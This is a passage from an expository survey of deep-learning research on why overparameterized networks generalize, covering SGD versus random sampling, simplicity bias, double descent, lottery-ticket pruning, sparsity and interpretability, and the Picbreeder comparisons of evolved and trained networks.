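ignoring logarithmic factors. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the size of the smallest good explanation as well as on the size of the network. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, and Madhow and Wang study it only to find out how much good prediction is possible without any help from the optimizer.

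Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with random sampling one function at a time. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a two-class task, and counted how often each pattern of labels on the test set appeared. They then estimated how often random sampling would produce the same patterns. For any function f that fits the training set S, Bayes's rule gives

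P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that a network with random weights computes f, and P(S) is the chance that it fits S. Since P(S) is the same for every f, any preference among the perfect fits is already there before training.

These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most likely functions had low error. SGD mostly found the same functions, at similar rates, so Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD is not the main source of the bias. They estimated the probabilities under random sampling with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that it therefore doesn't apply to practical ones.

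Peleg and Hein also repeated the Guess and Check experiment and found a flaw in its comparison of SGD with guessing. They produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, its networks averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and the guessed networks 82.8 percent. Starting weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the labels are right, and SGD barely changes the weights after that. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent. The guessed networks didn't improve with this change, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class scores highest.

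SGD improved nearly all the networks that Peleg and Hein had found by guessing, even though those networks already fitted every training label. Making the networks wider helped SGD but made little difference to guessing. SGD therefore has a useful bias of its own. The architecture has one too, since the networks found by guessing were right on new digits more often than the roughly half expected if they had learned nothing from the 16 training images.

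Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that gradient descent is sometimes necessary. They studied recovering a low-rank matrix from too few measurements, using a product of weight matrices. As the matrices get wider, guessing becomes no better than ignoring the data, whereas earlier theorems show that gradient descent can still succeed. Each entry of a wide random product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries become almost independent, so fitting some of them barely constrains the rest. Alexander and colleagues also proved that, for linear networks with suitably normalized weights, guessing improves with depth until it recovers the matrix perfectly. By contrast, Peleg and Hein had found that extra depth made guessing worse on small image datasets.

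Other evidence favours the volume account when there is more data. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, typical low-loss networks generally did at least as well as those trained with SGD, though the advantage was smaller in wider networks.

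Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the size of the training set might explain the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. To find how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid accuracy levels it has already visited often. The walk reaches combinations that guessing weights at random would almost never find. The table gives test accuracies on MNIST for the simplest of their three networks. The random-sampling column shows the most common test accuracy among the perfect fits, and "gradient descent" means every step used all the training images.

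| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the gap between random sampling and gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and most of the other comparisons in the study showed a similar decline. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Relative to SGD, its errors fell from 1.6 times as many to 1.4. Even 600 images is only a hundredth of MNIST's training set.

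The volume account also has to explain why training doesn't find perfect fits that predict even better. A network trained on all of MNIST fits any small part of it and predicts far better than a network trained on that part alone. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volume around such solutions by moving away from each one in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold. On the small dataset, the better predictors took up much less volume than the solutions that training on it normally finds. Adding data shrank both volumes, but the poor predictors' volume shrank faster. So a large volume goes with good prediction only relative to the data available, and some of the perfect fits that predict best are among the hardest for training to find.

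### A soft preference for simplicity

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that explaining why very flexible models predict well requires no special theory. The model should be able to fit anything but prefer simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it doesn't rule any solution out. One example is a polynomial that can include high powers of x, with a penalty that grows with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise.

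A standard theorem makes this precise. Give every possible solution h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error of a perfect fit on new data is then at most

√( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n )

Suppose a solution that takes k bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a perfect fit that takes 5,000 bits to describe has an error of at most 18.6 percent. Storing random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and the bound then exceeds 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. Unlike Rademacher complexity, description length differs between a network that has learned a compact rule and one that has memorized random labels. Wilson cites a bound of this kind, by Lotfi and colleagues, that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights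 to 16.6 percent.

Wilson also argues, partly from the Guess and Check results, that good prediction does not require the biases of stochastic training. Peleg and Hein's experiments weaken that argument but do not affect the theorem, which applies to any solution, regardless of how training found it. The preference for simplicity could come from the optimizer, from the volume of simple solutions, or from both.

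### Why more weights can improve prediction

Having more fits to choose from can make the chosen one better. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues made several models more and more complex and found that the prediction error rose to a sharp peak when the model could first fit every training example exactly, then fell again. Communications of the ACM calls the whole curve, in which the error falls, rises and falls again, "double descent".

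A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is always 0, but noise has given the only training example, x = 0.1, a target of 1. The model f(x) = ux has one weight and one equation to satisfy, so u must be 10, and the model predicts 10 at x = 1. The model f(x) = ux + v has infinitely many perfect fits. The least-norm one is about u = 0.10 and v = 0.99, which predicts 1.09 at x = 1. The extra weight lets the model fit the noisy example without a steep slope.

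The line also contains worse fits, such as u = 20 and v = −1, which predicts 19. Extra weights therefore help only if something selects a good fit from the larger set. This may be why greater width helped SGD but not guessing in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Wilson reproduces double descent with linear models, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

### Good predictions and readable mechanisms

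A bias towards functions that predict well doesn't necessarily favour mechanisms that people can read. A preference for small weights can favour one mechanism over another for reasons unrelated to readability. For example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the absolute-value network that splits its work by sign, but to 207 in the network that computes ReLU(10 − x) + 2·ReLU(x) − 10. A preference for small norm would therefore choose the network that splits by sign, but only because its weights are smaller, since a person can follow either one.

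Simplicity in Wilson's sense doesn't guarantee that a solution is interpretable either. It means a computer can store the solution in a small file, and a short program can be very hard to understand.

Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels it gives to the test images, so the volume experiments don't distinguish between networks that reach the same labels by different steps. Madhow and Wang's proof uses the small network only to show that many large networks predict well. A large network drawn at random can agree with the small one on nearly every input without carrying out any of its steps.

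## Lottery tickets: sparse subnetworks that train as well as the whole

Madhow and Wang's argument assumes that a large network can do a small network's job with only a few of its weights. Pruning experiments suggest that trained networks often can. To prune a network, researchers set some of its weights, usually the smallest, permanently to zero and then train the rest a little more. Many networks can lose over 90 percent of their weights without becoming less accurate. Until 2018, though, researchers generally found that these sparse networks learned slowly and predicted worse when retrained from new random weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that such a network could train well if its remaining weights were reset to the values they had before the large network was trained.

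### Train, prune, reset, repeat

The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns a network with random initial weights θ₀. A mask m is a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove, and m ⊙ θ₀ is the sparse network that remains. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss (its loss on images set aside to decide when to stop training) after j steps, and has test accuracy a at that point. The hypothesis predicts that for some mask with few ones, the sparse network, trained alone, reaches its lowest validation loss after j′ steps with test accuracy a′, where

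j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its connections happened to draw good initial weights. Their procedure for finding one has five steps:

1. Draw the initial weights θ₀ at random.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, prune the 20 percent of the remaining weights that are closest to zero (10 percent in the output layer).
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.
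5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

For example, a weight that starts at 0.3 and ends at −0.9 is kept and reset to 0.3, while one that starts at 0.4 and ends at 0.02 is permanently set to zero. About 21 percent of the weights remain after seven rounds, and about 3.5 percent remain after fifteen.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on MNIST with LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and about 266,000 weights. They trained it on 55,000 images and set aside the other 5,000 for validation. They used Adam, a version of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

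| Share of weights left | Number of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 56,000 | Fastest learning, with the lowest validation loss 38 percent sooner than in the full network |
| 13.5% | 36,000 | Test accuracy more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's |
| 3.6% | 9,600 | Same speed and test accuracy as the full network |
| 2% | 5,300 | Training accuracy still near 100 percent |

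Frankle and Carbin tested whether the mask alone explained the tickets' performance by keeping each mask and drawing new random weights. These networks fell below the full network's accuracy with 21 percent of the weights left, while the tickets did so only at 2.9 percent. At 21 percent, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as its re-randomized copies and was half a percentage point more accurate, or about 50 of the 10,000 test digits.

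Frankle and Carbin added random noise to a ticket's initial weights. Noise half as large as the weights' usual spread barely changed its accuracy, and even with noise three times that spread, the tickets did better than re-randomized networks. Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning the weights that were smallest before training, which would have made the search take much less computation, but the resulting networks did worse than re-randomized tickets.

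### Perfect fits that predict differently

By the end of training, all tickets and re-randomized copies of LeNet with at least 5 percent of the weights reached 100 percent training accuracy, but the tickets predicted better on new digits. A ticket and its copies have the same architecture, mask and training set, so they have the same set of possible perfect fits. They compute different functions, since their test accuracies differ, and the initial weights led training to one function rather than another. Liu and colleagues had to train on random labels first to produce a bad starting point, but here ordinary random weights were enough to produce one slightly worse than the ticket's.

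The differences were larger when Frankle and Carbin tested small networks with two, four and six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. At their best, the tickets beat the full networks' test accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points and learned 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast. Training accuracy again reached 100 percent for networks with at least 2 percent of their weights, so the tickets predicted new images better without fitting the training images better.

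The tickets can also fit the training data with fewer weights than images. The full LeNet has nearly five weights for each of its 55,000 training images. A ticket with 5 percent of those weights has about 13,300, or roughly one for every four images, and still labels every training image correctly. A ticket with 2 percent has about one weight for every ten images, and its training accuracy remains near 100 percent. If each label counts as one condition, these tickets are not overparameterized.

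The mask also holds information from the training labels, but not enough to make up the difference between the number of weights and the number of images. Specifying which 5,300 of 266,000 weights to keep takes at most about 38,000 bits, as much as 1,200 more weights of 32 bits each. That would bring the total to 6,500, still far fewer than the number of images. A network can therefore fit labels that follow a pattern, as the digits' labels do, with far fewer weights than examples. Vardi and colleagues had constructed networks that fit even arbitrary labels with fewer weights than examples, but they chose the weights by hand. In the LeNet experiments, ordinary training found the weights, although it needed a mask that came from training a larger network.

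Even the ticket with 13,300 weights, fewer than the number of training images, has infinitely many weight settings that label every training image correctly, because a correct label only requires the correct class to score higher than the others.

### What the experiments leave as a conjecture

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork, and that larger networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. They state that they did not test this. If it were true, most of a trained network would be unneeded, and interpretability research could concentrate on that subnetwork.

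The experiments show that a subnetwork can do well when it trains alone, but not that the same subnetwork was responsible for the full network's performance. The weights that later form the ticket move further than the others during the full network's training, which seems to support the conjecture. But pruning keeps weights that end up large, so it would tend to select weights that had moved a long way even if the full network's training had not singled out any subnetwork. Frankle and Carbin mention both explanations.

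A ticket's weights move further during training than the rest of the network's weights, which rules out the simpler explanation that tickets succeed because their initial weights are already almost right.

### Larger networks and rewinding

The original procedure worked less well on deeper networks. For a 20-million-weight VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate of 0.1 until they added a warmup, which raised the learning rate from zero over the first 10,000 steps.

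In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) examined the failures more closely. A pruned ResNet-50, reset to its initial weights, reached 73.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, 2.4 percentage points below the full network. A randomly pruned network of the same size reached 73.1 percent, so neither the carefully chosen mask nor the original initial weights helped much.

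Frankle and colleagues fixed this by resetting the surviving weights to their values after a short period of training, instead of their initial values. With this change, called rewinding, the pruned networks matched the full networks' accuracy. Frankle and colleagues call these "matching" subnetworks rather than winning tickets because they no longer start from random weights. For large networks, the evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the original hypothesis, namely that good sparse networks appear early in training rather than at initialization.

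To explain why a short period of training matters so much, they measured stability to SGD noise, which is the randomness in the order of the training examples and in how data augmentation alters them. They copied a network at some step of training, trained the two copies to the end with different noise, and measured the error barrier between them. They counted the network as stable if the barrier was less than two percentage points.

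Among the full networks, only the LeNet was stable at initialization. For the others, error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies started from identical weights. The initial weights therefore don't determine which region of weight space SGD ends up in. In each network, though, the region was determined fairly early in training, as the table shows. The percentages are shares of the whole training run, and the last column is for heavily pruned networks.

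| Network and data | Full network becomes stable | Pruned network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | At initialization | At initialization |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) | 500 steps (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.6%) | 1,000 steps (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 passes (20%) | 5 passes (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 passes (16%) | 6 passes (3.5%) |

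At these high levels of pruning, the pruned networks matched the full ones only when they were stable, and they became stable and accurate at nearly the same rewinding point. The changes that had made the original procedure work, such as warmup, also made the pruned networks stable from the start. Rewinding also helped pruned networks fit the training data, as the pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 reached zero training error only when their weights came from later in training.

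For ResNet-20, randomly pruned networks did as well as carefully pruned ones when more than 80 percent of the weights remained. When fewer than 13.4 percent remained, no rewinding point produced a subnetwork that trained as well as the full network.

### Masks that work on untrained weights

Masking alone can make an untrained network much more accurate. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to networks with random weights. Without a mask, such a network classifies about 10 percent of MNIST digits correctly. Zeroing the weights that would have ended up small after training raised accuracy to nearly 40 percent, and also zeroing those whose sign would have changed raised it to about 80 percent.

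Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that masking is a kind of training. Many of the weights that end up small were moving towards zero, so setting them to zero takes them where training would have taken them. To test this, they froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of setting them to zero, and the networks usually did worse. When they set to zero only the pruned weights that had been moving towards zero, and froze the rest at their initial values, the networks did as well as the original tickets or better.

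They then kept every weight fixed and used SGD to learn the mask. For the "best learned mask" column in the table, they also rescaled the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones and replaced each initial weight with a constant of the same sign.

| Network | Mask from trained weights | Learned mask | Best learned mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
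| Two convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 64.4% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The strong version of the lottery ticket hypothesis generalizes this result, holding that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well even if its weights are never trained. *Find a Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) lists theoretical work supporting this version, beginning with a 2020 paper by Malach and colleagues and including a 2022 result by da Cunha and colleagues for convolutional networks.

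A small calculation shows why such subnetworks should exist. Suppose a connection needs a weight of 0.49, and the random network has five routes between the same two neurons, with strengths 0.83, −0.47, 0.31, −0.64 and 0.12. Keeping only the first, third and fourth gives a total of 0.50. Five routes have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so the error shrinks quickly as routes are added. In a ReLU network, each route passes through an extra neuron, and its strength is the product of two random weights. One group of routes handles positive inputs and another handles negative ones. If the random network is wide enough, repeating this for every connection in a small network builds a close copy of that network inside the random one.

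By the same calculation, a wide enough random network would contain close copies of many small networks, including one that recognizes frogs and one that labels every frog a truck. Only some of these would have readable steps. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the whole network performs it in the same way. The mask may have created the mechanism by removing the weights that interfered with it.

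### What a ticket preserves

*Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) compared each ticket with the pruned solution it came from, which has the same mask but keeps its trained weights. The experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 rewound to its weights from training step 2,000.

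On ImageNet, the trained tickets ended up close to the pruned solution they came from, at a distance of 39, while networks with the same mask but random starting weights ended at a distance of 216. Loss stayed low along the straight line between the tickets and the pruned solution, but a loss barrier separated the randomly started networks from it. On MNIST, where the tickets started from their original initial weights, they were already somewhat nearer to the pruned solution before training, at 13.6 compared with 17.5 for random weights. This is compatible with Frankle and Carbin's finding that a ticket's weights move far during training, since the tickets still had most of the distance to cover.

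The next table compares the networks' predictions on ImageNet. All of them have 20 percent of ResNet-50's weights.

| Sparse networks | Test accuracy | Test images on which they disagree with the pruned solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.7% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, random starting weights | 71.2% | 20.3% |
| Networks trained and pruned from other initializations | 75.7% | 16.2% |

Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the pruned solution. That solution is not the only good one, since the networks in the last row started elsewhere and were just as accurate, yet gave a different answer on about one image in six. A ticket's mask and starting weights select one of many good predictors, and training the ticket again mostly returns to it. Tickets trained separately from the same rewound weights still disagreed with each other on 8.9 percent of the test images.

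If a ticket leads back to one particular solution, that would explain why its mask fails with new initial weights. A mask refers to neurons by position. It might keep neuron 17's connections to the top of the image because that neuron detects a horizontal stroke there. In a network with different initial weights, neuron 31 might detect that stroke instead, and the mask would cut the connections it needs.

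Adnan, Jain and colleagues tested this explanation in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025). They trained two full networks, A and B, from different initial weights and matched their neurons by comparing responses to the training images. They then rearranged A's mask to fit B's neurons and applied it to B's weights from early in training. With 10 percent of the weights left in a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the rearranged mask gave a test accuracy of 89.4 percent, compared with 88.7 percent for the original mask on the same weights and 91.2 percent for A's own ticket. Rearranging the mask recovered less than a third of the gap. It worked better in wider networks, whose neurons are easier to match, and in a VGG11 network it closely matched the ticket. Rewinding was still necessary, because neither the rearranged mask nor the ticket did well from the initial weights.

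The networks with rearranged masks also disagreed with each other more than ordinary tickets did, on 10.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images compared with 3.5 percent. Combining five of them gave 91.75 percent accuracy, slightly more than the 91.43 percent from five tickets, even though each was less accurate by itself. A mask can therefore work with new weights without making the network learn the same function.

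The signs of a ticket's initial weights also affect how well it trains. Zhou and colleagues found that re-randomized tickets trained well if each new weight had the same sign as the original initial weight. This held even when all the remaining weights in a layer started with the same magnitude. Other researchers reported that signs alone were not enough in larger networks. Oh and colleagues trace this to normalization layers, which have trained parameters of their own. Resetting those parameters removed the benefit of keeping the signs.

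They therefore changed the training that produces the mask. At each step, the network runs with normalization parameters at a random point between their initial and current values, so it learns not to depend on their trained values. They then applied the resulting network's mask and signs to fresh random weights. A ResNet-50 with 27 percent of its weights remaining reached 74.65 percent accuracy on ImageNet this way, compared with 74.48 percent for the sparse network that supplied the signs and 75.26 percent for the full network. Signs and a mask from the ordinary procedure gave 73.20 percent.

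So a list that gives each weight as positive, negative or absent can be enough for training to reach a good solution from random weights. On smaller image collections, Oh and colleagues found only low barriers between networks trained this way and the network that supplied the signs. The list seems to identify a region of weight space, much as Evci and colleagues found for tickets, but reading it would not show a person how the network recognizes a frog.

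### Different internal codes in a toy network

In most networks, researchers can't easily tell whether a ticket preserves the full network's internal mechanism, because they don't know what that mechanism is. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, used small networks whose mechanism they could read. Each network receives on/off variables and must detect whether any of several clauses is true. Each clause names four variables and is true when all four are on.

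A linear layer first mixes the variables together, so the next layer's weights look like noise. Multiplying the two layers' weight matrices undoes the mixing and shows how strongly each hidden neuron responds to each original variable. A neuron that counts in favour of a "yes" can detect a clause by having positive weights on all four of its variables, while one that counts against "yes" tends to have one positive weight and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes. One neuron can carry codes for several clauses, but they then interfere with each other.

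In one run, the full network reached an accuracy of 0.978. Removing three quarters of the hidden layer's weights and leaving the others at their trained values lowered accuracy to 0.725, so the removed weights had contributed to the network's accuracy. This goes against the idea that the ticket was already the working part of the network. Applying the same mask to the initial weights gave an accuracy of 0.856 before any retraining, because removing weights had created many new codes. Retraining raised it to 0.963.

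The full and sparse networks had similar accuracy but, in Bebchuk and Shavit's words, "completely different codes". In one case, a neuron that began retraining with a code for a clause would have ended up with four codes, but training moved that code to another neuron and left the first with three. A correct account of which neurons detect which clauses in the full network would therefore be wrong for the sparse one.

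The average overlap was higher in a separate experiment. With half of the hidden layer's weights left, tickets had the same code in the same neuron for 53 percent of the full network's codes, compared with 20 percent for random masks. The tickets' accuracy was 0.767, close to the full network's 0.771, while random masks gave 0.736. Tickets recovered more codes when Bebchuk and Shavit ignored which neuron carried them, so they matched the full network's general method, detecting clauses with these patterns, more closely than its assignment of codes to neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas, and it isn't clear what would play the role of these codes in an image classifier.

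### Whether sparse networks are easier to read

Pruning should make a network easier to inspect, at least in that it leaves fewer weights to examine. In the LeNet experiments, a neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights before pruning and an average of about 28 in the ticket that still matches the full network. Some of the mask's pattern is also easy to understand. Many pixels keep few of their outgoing connections, as Frankle and Carbin would expect for uninformative pixels at the edges of the image.

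But fewer connections don't necessarily give the neurons clearer roles. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered whether pruning would improve interpretability by clearing away clutter, reduce it by squeezing several concepts into the same neurons, or make no difference. They applied network dissection to ResNet-50. This technique takes a large set of images in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to a given colour, texture, object or scene, and finds the regions where a neuron responds most strongly. The neuron counts as interpretable if those regions overlap enough with the regions marked for some concept. The required overlap is low, just over 5 percent of the two regions' combined area.

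Pruning barely changed the number of interpretable neurons until only 16.8 percent of the weights remained. The number then declined gradually as accuracy began to fall. With 89 percent of the weights gone, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable neurons were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those still matched the same concept. Frankle and Bau had rewound the network after each round of pruning, so it could have learned different features. Evci and colleagues found that tickets mostly relearn an existing solution, which would help explain why many neurons kept their roles.

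Network dissection measures neurons one at a time, so it would not detect whether the steps from one neuron to the next had become easier for a person to trace. Other researchers have looked for such an improvement in the connections between neurons. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines a module as a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. Small image classifiers were more modular after training and pruning than at random initialization, and often more modular than random networks with the same distribution of weights. However, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, made its weights more modular but not its computation.

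A different approach is to make the network sparse during training, so that it has to learn a solution that uses few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI did this with small language models by forcing most of the weights to zero. A circuit is a part of a trained network that reproduces a given behaviour when run alone. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task, and compared the sparse models with dense ones that predicted text about equally well.

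The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. The researchers also tested removing only the circuits from the model, which severely damaged performance on the task. This check matters because a subnetwork that can do a task by itself might not be the part the whole model relies on.

Two models can therefore predict about equally well overall while one needs a circuit many times larger for the same simple task. The smaller circuits came from restricting the weights, and good prediction alone had not produced them in the dense models. The restriction also removes some of the ability to model language, and it yields a new model without directly explaining an existing one. To address this second problem, the researchers experimented with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the internal activity of an existing dense model and that of a sparse model trained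 alongside it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have roles that can be described. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each, so it may have no single role. The study covered a sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its tests, a far larger share than in the dense ones. The study also concludes that a large fraction of all the weights in the sparse models have an explanation, but this includes the zero weights, which are trivially easy to explain. The share of nonzero weights is more informative because only those weights affect the computation.

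## Networks with the same outputs and different internal workings

The sparse and dense language models predicted text about equally well, but their predictions were not identical, so their circuits may differ partly because the models compute different functions. A better-controlled test compares the mechanisms of two networks that compute the same function.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

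Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, made this comparison with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows the network's output across its entire input space. An image classifier's function can't be displayed this way.

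Each hidden neuron can also be viewed as a picture. It produces one number for every position, so colouring the positions by that number shows everything the neuron does. A neuron that responds to the horizontal coordinate appears as a left-to-right gradient, and one that responds to distance from the centre appears as rings.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, then produced the next generation by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons and connections. Picbreeder set no target, and one lineage happened to produce a picture of a skull.

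Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They gave a second network the same layers and activation functions but random weights, and trained it to reproduce the 65,536 pixels of the skull image. They call the method conventional SGD, although each step used all the pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked the same.

The neurons in the two networks look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron pictures. In the trained network, many neurons show irregular, finely detailed patterns that look little like a skull, and the symmetry appears only in the output layer.

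Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal workings fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means that the network stores one piece of information in several disconnected places, and "entangled" means that parts that should be independent interfere with each other.

Suppose a strip of pixels should have brightness 3|x|, where x is the distance to the right of the middle. One network computes |x| and multiplies it by 3. Another computes 3·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x). Changing the 3 in the first network to a 4 makes both sides steeper, but changing one 3 in the second network to a 4 affects only one side, because this network is fractured and stores the slope twice. The earlier network that computes ReLU(10 − x) + 2·ReLU(x) − 10 is entangled, since multiplying its first term by 1.1 makes the left side steeper and the right side flatter, and raises the middle from 0 to 1.

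Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights of the skull networks one at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no recognizable meaning and almost always broke its symmetry. They selected the best examples from each network and also published the complete set.

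The same contrast appears in the networks that draw a butterfly and an apple. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder apple network swings the stem from side to side, while changing a weight in the trained version often alters the stem, body and colour together.

### Objections and follow-up tests

The trained network could be orderly even if its individual neurons don't look it, because each meaningful feature could be a mixture of several neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues looked at the principal components of each layer's activity. In the trained network, these were slightly more organized than the neurons, but far less organized than the Picbreeder network's neurons. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how features line up with neurons. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's skull was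 still distorted. These checks would not rule out a more complicated orderly description.

Picbreeder networks also mix unusual activation functions, such as sines and bell curves, some of which produce symmetry or repetition almost automatically. Networks trained with only ReLU neurons drew the same three pictures and were fractured too, so the unusual functions did not cause the fracturing. But Kumar and colleagues had no evolved ReLU network to compare with these, so the unusual functions may still have contributed to the order in the Picbreeder networks.

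The two skulls also had different histories. Symmetry appeared among the Picbreeder skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and people may have selected for it because they find symmetry attractive. The other network started with random weights and was trained directly on the finished picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause of the internal differences. Kumar and colleagues point to a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley, which used NEAT to evolve networks toward fixed Picbreeder images without human selection. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that training toward a fixed target may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

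In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents replaced Picbreeder's human users. A skull image they evolved also changed smoothly when the researchers perturbed its network, and the network's internal representation was less fractured than that of a network trained directly on a skull image with gradient descent.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the butterfly experiment and again found irregular neurons after ordinary training. To get a more orderly network, they added a second network that compresses the first network's internal activity through a very narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it. Training penalizes the first network when the reconstruction is poor, which favors regular activity. In successful runs, more of the neurons were symmetric and some traced the butterfly's main shape. The result depended on the random initialization,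 and the two networks they display drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Gradient descent can therefore find a more orderly mechanism for drawing nearly the same picture, but in these experiments it did so only with the added penalty.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, scored networks by changing each nonzero weight in turn. They used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the picture was judged to still show one. Networks pruned by the lottery ticket method scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, so sparsity alone did not make them orderly.

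Do and colleagues got scores above zero by repeatedly removing neurons whose pictures closely resembled another neuron's in the same layer, and then retraining. In one case, this cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left many symmetric neurons. For each image, the score was highest at a particular depth and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks. The score depends on the vision-language model's judgement, which Do and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect measure.

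They argue that orderly solutions make up a smaller share of the good fits as networks get wider, which would explain why ordinary training misses them. But their estimates of this share are inconsistent. At the ideal width and depth, they put it close to 100 percent in the text, while their table of predictions lists 4.7 percent for the simplest task.

### Two ways to add on a circle

A network trained on arithmetic can be compared with known rules, whereas recognizing a picture has no single correct method. In modular addition, the answer to a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols, so it has to learn from examples how the numbers are related.

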